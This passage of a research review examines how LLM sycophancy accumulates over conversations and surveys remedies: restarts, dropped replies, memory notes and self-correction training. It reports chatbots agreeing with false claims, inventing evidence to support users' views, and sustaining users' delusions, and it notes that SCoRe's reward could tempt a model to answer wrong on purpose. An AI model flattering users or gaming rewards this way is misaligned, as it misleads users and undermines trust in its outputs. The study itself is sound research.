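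Unrelated text had much the same effect. Jain and colleagues filled the history with conversations that ChatGPT generated about facts and writing tasks, matched in length to the students' own. Sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news article from MIT EECS, one of the university departments involved, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the length. The generated conversations also show an assistant that keeps doing what the user asks, so a model could be inferring an accommodating character from them. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the researchers excluded its gibberish responses, which it produced with 55% of the generated histories and 38% of the real ones.

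The memory profile, which describes the user instead of including the assistant's replies, had the largest effect on three of the models. It also came with an instruction to personalise the answer. A model can evidently become much more agreeable without reading any earlier agreement.

In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of US policy matched their own politics. A conversation history made the match closer only when the model could work out the student's views from it, which suggests that the effect came from the user's messages. In both tests, the histories covered whatever the students happened to talk about, and nobody counted how often the chatbot had agreed with them. The study therefore can't show whether students who had received more agreement later received even more.

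### Debates and long reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe. In another, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. The table shows how often the models changed sides.

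| Model | After a debate | After persuasion with relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% |

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. For the safety requests, they picked cases in which one model was willing to help and the other refused. Changing sides also isn't necessarily an error, since some of the arguments may have been good.

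In a test of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the models' stated answers changed early and then mostly levelled off. Their behaviour, measured by which software tools they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. The early change in answers is hard to reconcile with strong compounding, but compounding would be hard to detect in a single stated choice, because a model that has already changed sides can't change any further. The slower change in behaviour fits a gradual build-up better, though the persuader also added new arguments in every round.

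Either model's messages could explain these results. By the second question, the history contained the other model's arguments and all of the tested model's replies, including any concessions. Geng and colleagues didn't replace either model's messages.

Their reading test comes closer to separating the two, because the model read political books and articles instead of holding a conversation. After reading up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Those changes can't come from earlier agreement with a user. They probably aren't just random variation either, at least for GPT-5, which changed only 1.7% of its answers after a web research task that left much shorter extracts in its history.

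When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, the changes did not consistently shrink. The general slant of a text may therefore matter as well as its specific claims. If conversations work the same way, a cook who confidently makes many mistaken claims could make a model more receptive to the next one, regardless of how the model replied to the earlier ones.

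### The loop that runs through the person

A real cook reads the replies, so agreement can also build up through the cook's own confidence. Suppose the cook is 60% sure that water boils hotter in the mountains, and the model agrees only because the cook said so. If the cook treats the model's agreement as independent evidence that doubles the odds, the cook's confidence rises to 75%. The cook's next message is then firmer: "It's definitely hotter up here." The model may treat this firmness as a sign that the cook has good grounds for the claim, and raise its own estimate. Both would then be more confident without any new evidence about water.

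This loop doesn't require the model to see its earlier replies. If software deleted them before every turn, the cook's growing confidence would still show in the cook's messages.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to explain delusional spiralling, in which people come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of something outlandish. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases.

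Their simulated user is unsure which of two views is true and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the views, chosen at random in proportion to the user's current belief. A user who is 70% sure of a view states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each one supports the true view with a probability of 60% and the false view with a probability of 40%.
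3. The chatbot reports one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the view the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds on the false view are therefore

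1.5ⁿ,

where n is the number of reports for it minus the number against it. The user becomes 99% sure of the false view when n reaches 12. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π.

Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became more common as π rose, and the increase was statistically significant even at π = 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of users became sure of the false view, and the rest became sure of the true one for equally bad reasons. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, caused fewer spirals at every level of π.

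The result matters for self-conditioning because the chatbot's support for the false view clusters even though π never changes. The chatbot is exactly as sycophantic in round 100 as in round 1, and its earlier replies have no direct effect on its later ones. If it is always sycophantic, its second reply supports the false view in 60% of conversations where the first one did and in 40% of the others. Someone reading only the transcripts could easily conclude that one agreement had made the chatbot more willing to agree again.

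Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but did not stop them. If the user keeps stating the false view, a fully sycophantic chatbot can still support it with a true fact in about 64% of rounds, which is the chance that at least one of the two available pieces of evidence favors that view (1 − 0.6²).

### How much the model of the user proves

Calling the user an ideal Bayesian is a little misleading, because the user reasons flawlessly but from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also tested an informed user, who knows how sycophancy works and estimates π during the conversation. Spirals were much rarer with this user, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 they became less frequent, because the user could spot a very sycophantic chatbot. Selected true facts misled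 the informed user more than invented ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

Probability theory limits how badly the informed user can do. When a view is false, the odds that a user with a correct picture of the situation gives it stay the same on average. Those odds start at 1:1, so the chance that they ever reach 99:1 is at most 1 in 99. This limit is an average over all the values of π that the user considered possible at the start, so the risk at a particular value can be higher. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining risk is small but argue that it still matters for products with a billion users.

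Real people may do better or worse than the simulated user. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while the cook has a guidebook and perhaps a thermometer. But two people in cases covered by the press came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiralling anyway.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes earlier explanations of how users become delusional as heuristic and offers a more formal one. In its model, a user's opinion has two stable states, one of them delusional, and sycophantic feedback above a critical strength amplifies the user's initial leaning. This account also tracks the user's beliefs, so it leaves open whether the chatbot's replies affect what it says next.

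### Separating the loop from self-influence in chat logs

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the feedback loop between user and chatbot and the chatbot's influence on itself in the same conversations. They analysed 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. An AI labeller marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

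*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a companion study, reports that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The chatbots often restated a user's idea and extended it.

Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of further ones, and this effect fades over time. The table gives the results for each path. A half-life of two turns means that the effect halves after the influenced speaker has taken two more turns.

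| Path | Half-life, in turns | Average increase in the log odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to itself | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| User to themselves | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 0.5 | 0.24 |

On average, the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages multiplied the odds of another such message from it by about 3 (e^1.09), compared with about 1.3 for the user's delusional messages. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and its own messages then sustained the delusion. The chatbot also affected the users, since the statistical model fitted the data significantly worse without that effect.

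This is the most direct evidence from real conversations that a chatbot's endorsements sustain themselves. As Mehta and colleagues stress, the evidence is observational, because provoking delusions in an experiment would be unethical. There are also reasons to think the figure for the chatbot's self-influence is too high.

The statistical model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation. If someone spends one long conversation on a theory that the chatbot is conscious and another on recipes, the delusional messages will cluster in the first. The model can account for that clustering only through influence that fades slowly, and the chatbot's influence on itself fades most slowly. The labeller also read each message together with the three before it, so one mistaken label could make the next one more likely. A user who writes only "go on" asks for more of the same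 without endorsing anything.

The people in the sample had already come to serious harm, so the effect sizes may not apply to ordinary users. A researcher could test the finding without involving anyone vulnerable by editing donated logs. They would replay the users' messages to a current model, with the chatbot's delusional replies either left in or made neutral, and compare what the model writes next.

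### Repeating, building on and spreading

The case that one agreement leads to another is much stronger for some outcomes than for others. In the mountain hut example, the model might repeat that water boils hotter there, give a thermometer reading of 110 °C, or accept the claim about vitamin C.

There is strong evidence that an earlier reply makes a model more likely to repeat the same position. Planted stances and visible first answers both had this effect when no user was arguing for them. It is unclear how much the model's agreement adds when the user's claim is also in the history, as it always is after a real agreement error. The takeover tests show that models rarely correct an earlier sycophantic exchange, but the users' messages could explain much of that.

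The evidence that models build on a concession is moderate. Models carried a wrong count forward through an entire ledger, copied settings from their earlier code into new code where the settings didn't belong, and wrote solutions that resembled the wrong drafts they had read. But no user had asserted anything false in any of these tasks. The cook's claim implies a high thermometer reading whether or not the model endorsed it, so an experiment would have to show that the endorsement makes 110 °C more likely than the claim alone does.

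The evidence that agreement spreads to unrelated claims is weak. Some support comes from models without thinking that kept running totals, where old errors led to different new ones, and from tests in which many consistent planted replies could shift a model's apparent character. Jain and colleagues found more agreement on new personal questions after real conversations, but unrelated text often raised agreement nearly as much, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. There is also some evidence against it. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations to Gemma, its internal representation of what was true changed on the topic discussed but hardly at all on basic science.

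## Starting afresh, dropping replies and summarising

The simplest remedies for agreement errors change the model's input without changing its weights. A user can open a new chat, and a developer can delete old replies, shorten the history or replace it with a summary. But deleting the model's agreement with a false claim, such as a cook's claim that water boils hotter in the mountains, doesn't remove the original cause of the error if the claim itself stays in the text.

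The table shows what each remedy would do in the mountain hut conversation when the cook asks what a thermometer would read in the boiling water.

| Remedy | What the model no longer reads | What it still reads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chat with the thermometer question alone | Everything earlier | The question | The altitude is missing, so the model may say 100 °C |
| New chat in which the cook repeats everything | Its own replies | The false claim | Anything useful in the old replies |
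| Same chat with the old replies blanked out | Its own replies | The false claim | Anything useful in the old replies |
| Latest exchange only | The false claim and its first agreement | Its wrong advice about the pasta | All older details |
| Summary of the conversation | Whatever the summary omits | Possibly the false claim, stated as a fact | An extra step to write the summary |
| Repair of one reply | The faulty reply, if the repair finds it | The rest of the conversation | Extra work for the model or the user |

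Most research on these remedies measured accuracy, task success or the quality of replies. The exception is *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), which measured agreement with users' false beliefs.

### Repeating everything in a new chat

A new chat helps most when the model's own guesses caused the trouble. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming and school mathematics, into pieces. For example, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later adds that Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting.

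Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the user gave the instruction in parts than when the user gave it all at once. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on those assumptions after the user supplied the facts. Two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest. Translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no such loss, probably because each part hardly depends on the others.

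Laban and colleagues then tested whether repeating the user's information would help. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
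| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the pieces at the end recovered about half of the loss. Scores were still 14 points lower for GPT-4o and 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini than when the same information was given in a single message in a new chat. The most likely reason is that the models' premature answers were still in the conversation, although the longer text may also have contributed. In practice, software also can't predict which of a user's messages will be the last.

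One recommendation is that users start again when a conversation goes wrong. They can ask the model to consolidate everything they have said so far, then paste the result into a new chat.

The simulated users never said anything false, so a new chat removed the cause of the errors. But the cook's consolidated message would still include the false claim about boiling water, and the model would have to judge it again. The model would be more likely than average to get it wrong, because conversations that went wrong tend to involve the false claims it accepts most easily.

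Suppose one false claim in five fools a model 80% of the time, and the others fool it 5% of the time. The model then agrees with 20% of all false claims, and 80% of those agreements involve the persuasive ones. If users restart every conversation in which it agreed and repeat the claim, it will agree again in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 65%

of them. Restarting therefore corrects only 35% of the errors, although the model handles 80% of false claims correctly. The cook would do better to leave the claim out and ask at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. However, someone who is sure of the claim has little reason to do that.

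### Restarting automatically

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, built software that determines when to restart a conversation. It measures the model's uncertainty by averaging the entropy of the next-token probabilities over each reply. If this average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there without the old replies. Each restart requires two extra runs of the model.

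On the same kind of split instructions, GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it scored with all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 44.3 to 71.8, compared with 73.8 with a single message.

The restarts probably can't explain all of this improvement. GPT-4o restarted about once in every 51 pieces, and a typical task had six pieces, so roughly one conversation in eight or nine included a restart. Even if every restart turned a complete failure into a success, the average would rise by only about 12 of the 24 points. The rate is an average over several tasks, though, so restarts may have been more common on some of them. Differences in set-up could also account for part of the gain, because Khalid and colleagues took the scores without restarts from Laban and colleagues' study instead of rerunning those conversations.

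Comparing ways of timing the restarts avoids that problem. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote database queries, restarts triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 40 points, compared with 26 for restarts at fixed intervals, but the entropy method also restarted about twice as often. On function-calling tasks, the entropy method gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for fixed intervals, and restarted less often.

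Entropy may be a poor warning sign for agreement errors, because a model can agree without any visible uncertainty. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of a model's answers fell as a planted mistake was repeated. Rewriting the user's messages could also make a claim harder to question, for example by turning "I think water boils hotter up here" into "Given that water boils hotter at 3,000 metres". Khalid and colleagues warn that a restart can lose details that appeared only in the model's replies.

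### Dropping replies from real conversations

Real conversations often change subject, and users rarely reveal a single task piece by piece. Huang and colleagues therefore tested shorter histories on chats from two public collections, on subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from the full history and from four reduced versions:

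- the user's messages, with a placeholder instead of each old reply;
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each old reply;
- only the latest exchange before the current message;
- only the current message.

GPT-5 compared each result with the reply written from the full history. It judged which reply answered the user more clearly and accurately, and which stayed on topic. Its judgements matched those of human annotators at least 90% of the time.

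One-sentence summaries worked best, often better than the full history. They also shortened the median reply by about 25%, since models that could read their old replies in full tended to repeat them. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough. Quality fell modestly with placeholders and much more when everything was removed. The summaries and the latest exchange used roughly an eighth as much text as the full history.

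One reason is that models could answer 36.4% of the users' later messages without reading anything earlier. To answer many of the others, they needed only the user's earlier messages. For example, one user rejected a design for storage drives and gave specifications detailed enough for the model to start again.

However, some messages made no sense without the model's earlier reply. A user who had asked for citations wrote "The second one is not working", which is clear only with the model's list in view. People who fix a program over several turns also refer to the model's earlier code. If the cook asked for the model's cooking times in a table, and a placeholder had replaced the reply that gave them, the model would have no times to copy and might invent some.

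In the main test, the old replies came from public collections, not from the models being tested. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, replacing them with placeholders often worked about as well as keeping the full history. On split mathematics problems like those used by Laban and colleagues, leaving out the old replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

They also had another model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for errors carried over from earlier replies, and it flagged 104 (14%). The most common problem was sticking to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else (39 cases), followed by reusing wrong code (30) and repeating an invented fact (27).

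When Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 of these problems disappeared. Length alone evidently didn't cause them, but this result was almost certain, because a model can't repeat an invented fact it hasn't read unless it happens to invent the same one again.

None of these studies measured agreement errors. With a shorter history, a model could produce answers of the same quality and still agree with false claims just as often. Dropping old replies could even make agreement more common, because it removes the model's corrections as well as its mistakes. If the model had told the cook that water boils at about 90 °C, replacing that reply with a placeholder would leave only the cook's claim in the history.

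### Deciding which replies to keep

Since old replies are sometimes essential, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to include them. It estimates the probability P that the judge will prefer an answer written with the old replies, based on features such as the length of the history and the kind of request. The software then subtracts a penalty for length:

S = P − λ(l/l̄),

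where l is the length of the old replies, l̄ is their average length across all conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The software includes the replies if S reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose λ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.2 and P is 0.3. If the old replies are of average length, S is 0.25 and the software includes them. If they are three times as long, S is 0.15 and the software leaves them out. With GPT-5.2, this method kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% as many tokens.

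That is a modest reduction, and the classifier isn't designed to detect false statements. It learns whether old replies tend to improve the next answer, so it might keep the model's agreement with the cook only because the thermometer question follows on from it.

Sinha and colleagues tried a simpler rule in their running-total task, keeping only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma 3 12B updated the total accurately. The task suits this approach unusually well, though, because the model never needs the older totals.

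The rule would help less in the mountain hut example. Keeping only the latest exchange would remove the cook's claim and the model's first agreement, but not the advice to cook the pasta for less time. That advice implies hotter water, so the model could still arrive at 110 °C.

### Checking and repairing earlier replies

A model could also keep its earlier replies and check them. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at every turn, and to recalculate it from the whole history if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks soon filled the context window, and accuracy then fell more sharply than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

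Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning up wrong drafts before the model used them. In one method, the model rewrites the draft to improve it. In the other, it works out a general strategy without the draft, then keeps only the draft's correct and useful steps. The table gives accuracy on their 132 very hard science questions. None of the final prompts told the model to check the draft.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
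|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 38.2% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |

Filtering removed most or all of the damage on these questions, while rewriting removed much less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wrong draft still misleads the model during rewriting, whereas filtering starts from a strategy the draft hasn't influenced.

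The results were less consistent elsewhere. On a code-reasoning test, Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% with filtered drafts and 75.8% with no draft. On one mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B did better with rewritten drafts (62.2%) than with filtered ones (45.8%). Filtering and rewriting both at least double the computation.

In the mountain hut example, software could filter the conversation by asking the model in a separate chat how altitude affects the boiling point, then removing earlier replies that conflict with the answer. The answer would also show that the cook's claim is false. But Cheng and colleagues measured only accuracy, and no user in their tests insisted on a wrong answer.

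Morosini and colleagues try to find the particular exchange that the assistant misunderstood. Their method, Loci, starts from a list of things the user might want and treats each exchange as ruling some of them out. When the user rejects a suggestion, Loci estimates the probability of each remaining possibility. Each exchange then gets a score,

c = Σ b(x),

where b(x) is the probability of possibility x and the sum covers everything that the assistant ruled out because of that exchange. Suppose three flights have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the assistant's reading of one message ruled out the 50% and 20% flights, that exchange scores 70% and is a strong suspect. Loci discards the assistant's reading if the score is high, asks the user to confirm it if the score is middling, and leaves it alone if the score is low.

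They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed 8.1 more interactions on average with Loci and 41.8 if it restarted. A restart threw away correct answers along with the mistake, and the assistant could misunderstand the same things again. In booking dialogues, where a single question could recover a lost detail, the difference was much smaller, at 2.6 interactions against 3.2.

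As it stands, Loci would not repair the mountain hut conversation, because it starts when the user rejects something and the cook is satisfied. It also assumes that the user's answers are right and that the assistant misunderstood them, but the cook would say yes if asked to confirm that water boils hotter in the mountains. Morosini and colleagues mention that a stronger model or a software tool could check the answers instead. A tool that looked up boiling points would catch this mistake.

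### How summaries and notes can preserve a mistake

A summary of the mountain hut conversation might read, "Water boils at a higher temperature at the hut, so the pasta needs less time." This presents the cook's belief as fact and omits that the model agreed without checking. Summarising only the model's replies, as Huang and colleagues did, has a similar risk. In "The assistant confirmed that water boils hotter at altitude", the word "confirmed" makes the agreement sound like independent evidence.

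Bensal and colleagues tested whether this kind of compression affects sycophancy. They studied memory systems, which extract short notes from a conversation and insert them into later ones. Their benchmark, MIST, contains 598 simulated conversations. In each, the user expresses a misconception about science or medicine, or a principle that would excuse the wrong choice in a moral dilemma. The model then answers a multiple-choice question on the same matter.

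Their measure starts with the questions a model answers correctly with no history. Sycophancy is the share of these on which it switches to the option the user's view supports. The table shows results for moral dilemmas when the model is given either the full conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems.

| Model | Full conversation | Zep notes | MemOS notes | Mem0 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
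| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 15.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 21.0% | 47.9% | 55.3% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 17.3% | 30.6% | 46.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 31.8% | 61.1% | 69.8% |

Notes had a much smaller effect on questions about science and medicine. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's option on 4.9% of these questions with the full conversation and 7.8% with Mem0. In another set of runs, it switched on 4.8% with no history, presumably by chance, so the full conversation had no detectable effect.

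A memory note can mislead a later model even if it correctly records who held a belief. In one example, a user says that 115° is a realistic normal limit for bending the knee, and the assistant calls this a sensible maximum. The memory system records that the user thinks 115° is the maximum, but the note does not include the fact that the usual range extends to 135°.

Bensal and colleagues also varied how the assistant had treated the user's view in the earlier conversation. The table gives GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas.

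| Earlier conversation | Full conversation | Zep notes | MemOS notes | Mem0 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the user's view | 15.5% | 24.8% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| Assistant criticised it | 5.3% | 15.7% | 31.0% | 42.1% |
| Assistant criticised it and the user accepted the correction | 0.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.9% |

With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 sided with the user about three times as often after a supportive assistant as after a critical one, though the difference was small on science and medicine (6.4% against 4.4%). This comparison is close to the experiment needed to show that one agreement leads to another. However, the simulated user wrote new messages in response to each kind of assistant, so the user's side of the conversation changed too. The final question was also about the same belief rather than a new one.

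The table also shows that removing replies can make results worse. Even when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view, GPT-5.2 did much better with the whole conversation (15.5%) than with Mem0's notes (43.7%). When the assistant had criticised the view instead, the Mem0 results barely changed. Bensal and colleagues suspect that Mem0 and MemOS take their notes mainly from the user's messages and so lose the assistant's corrections.

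The way software presents the notes also matters. In a separate test on the moral dilemmas, sycophancy was 31.2% with notes and the usual memory prompt. When the researchers put the full conversation into the same prompt, it was 21.4%, and with a minimal prompt it fell to 12.6%. Length mattered less. When they replaced the notes with summaries of various lengths, the shorter ones did not produce significantly more sycophancy.

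They then tried three remedies for Mem0, using GPT-5.2. The last column gives accuracy on a separate test of remembering facts from long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Memory for facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| A warning that notes may contain opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes taken from the assistant's messages as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
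| A summary that records what each speaker said | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were 15–25% as long as the original conversations and did not reduce accuracy on the memory test, but they produced about twice as much sycophancy as the full conversations. The researchers had to label the assistant's messages as the user's to include them in the notes, which obscured who said what. Including them still halved the rate of sycophancy.

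A summary of the mountain hut conversation should therefore record that the claim came from the cook and that the model agreed without checking it. Bensal and colleagues did not test summaries that give the basis for each statement. In their experiments, sycophancy fell more when the user accepted a correction than with any of these changes to Mem0, but the model never offered the cook a correction to accept.

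## Training on mistakes and their corrections

All the remedies described so far change a model's input without changing its weights. A developer can also train the model to recover when its history already contains a mistake. Suitable mistakes to train on are hard to find, because a model that has learnt to correct someone else's mistakes may still miss its own. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, and only some of the later studies measured agreement with a user.

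### The DAgger loop

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the training method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects a learner's mistakes by letting it make them. For a program that learns to steer from a careful driver, it works like this:

1. Record the driver and train the program to copy the recordings.
2. Let the program steer, and record the situations it gets into, including those near the verge.
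3. Have the driver say what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, retrain the program and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the version that does best in a final check.

With plain copying, the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the length. To see how DAgger avoids this, suppose the program steers for a while and the driver then takes over. Letting the program steer for one more step matters only if it departs from what the driver would have done there, which happens with probability e. Let u be the most that one such departure can add to the total cost when the driver takes over straight afterwards. The extra step then costs at most eu on average, and handing over all T steps one at a time costs at most

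euT.

Here e is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, which are the ones DAgger trains on. With e = 0.1%, T = 100 and u = 3, the limit is 0.3 spoilt steps, compared with 10 under the eT² limit for plain copying. The limit is this low only because u is small, which requires the driver to be able to get back on course quickly.

In a conversation, the situation is the history so far, and the expert's label is the reply the model should give next. Suppose the model has agreed with a cook that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, and the cook then asks how long to boil pasta there. A good label would be "I was wrong to agree earlier. Water boils at about 90 °C up there, so the pasta needs longer." Answering only "longer" would be correct, but it would leave the cook with two contradictory statements. If the cook accepts the correction, one turn is enough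 to stop the conversation from building on the error.

This is harder than steering for two reasons. The expert has to know that the claim is false, and a human labeller may share the cook's misconception. The cook's next message also depends on what the model just said, so someone has to play the cook once the model's replies differ from those in the stored conversations.

### Mistakes written in advance

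Writing the mistakes and corrections into the training text beforehand would take fewer resources. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Physics of Language Models*, using computer-generated school mathematics problems. The models typically went wrong by starting to calculate a quantity before they had the numbers it depended on. The researchers inserted such false starts into correct solutions, each followed by a marker that meant "go back", and trained models from scratch on this "retry data".

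On problems much longer than those in training, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when each step in the training data had a 50% chance of a false start followed by a correction. The models with and without this data trained on the same number of tokens, so the model with it saw fewer problems. Training on false starts also didn't make them common in the model's own solutions. A model trained with a 20% chance of a false start at each step made fewer than 0.3 per problem, because the correct step was still the most likely continuation.

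Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Even in models trained only on correct solutions, a simple classifier could predict from the internal activations whether a quantity was ready to be computed, with 99% accuracy overall. But when the software used this signal to go back and try again, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on retry data didn't teach the models to correct mistakes either. Full fine-tuning did, but it needed about as much data as the original training. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B did badly after reading wrong drafts, even when it had identified them as wrong.

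Later work was less encouraging about adding the skill after pre-training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. One in five of the training solutions contained one to four artificial errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training never rewarded the model for producing the errors.

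Training on artificial errors and their corrections raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions alone. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third. Wu and colleagues then gave the models partial solutions that ended in either an artificial error or a natural one, made by a twin model trained without artificial errors. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the artificial errors and 20% of the natural ones.

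The artificial errors resembled the models' natural errors but differed in where they occurred. At least 95% of each model's natural multiplication errors had an exact match among 10,000 samples from the error generator. The generator could put a wrong digit anywhere, whereas a model writes one where it gives that digit a high probability, and it probably still does a moment later. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the same wrong step.

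The results for retry data may have been better because those models were trained on errors from the start, and on many more of them. The false starts in that data were also easy to detect.

The same problem can arise when training data for agreement errors is scripted. A developer could write conversations in which the assistant agrees that the Sun orbits the Earth and later apologises. A model that would never accept that claim would learn to retract an agreement it doesn't give. It needs practice in retracting its agreement with claims it does accept, which are ones that it treats as plausible or that come from a persuasive user.

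### Learning from its own attempts

On-policy data is data made from the outputs of the model being trained. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed why it matters for correction. The models solved a problem, were told that there might be an error, and tried again. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, as shares of all problems.

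| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Stored pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before this training, asking the model to check its answer did more harm than good. Fine-tuning on stored pairs mostly prevented the harm but barely increased the number of corrections. As the fine-tuning continued, the model got better at correcting stored first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, the model stopped changing its answers.

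Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts had a similar problem. The model could earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and then repeating it, so it learnt little about correction. SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, uses two stages to prevent this. In the first, the training rewards only the second answer and penalises any drift in the first, which forces the two apart. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

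bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, the second answer earns 3 points for fixing a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for spoiling a right answer.

Under this scoring, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, while two right answers earn only 2, so a model could gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that the model did this. The accuracy of first answers rose in mathematics and fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% in a programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

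The programming test also showed that correcting another model's mistakes is different from correcting one's own. Fine-tuning on stored pairs was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing another model's programs (59.8% fixed, compared with 60.6%). When the model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with stored pairs and rose by 12.2 points with SCoRe.

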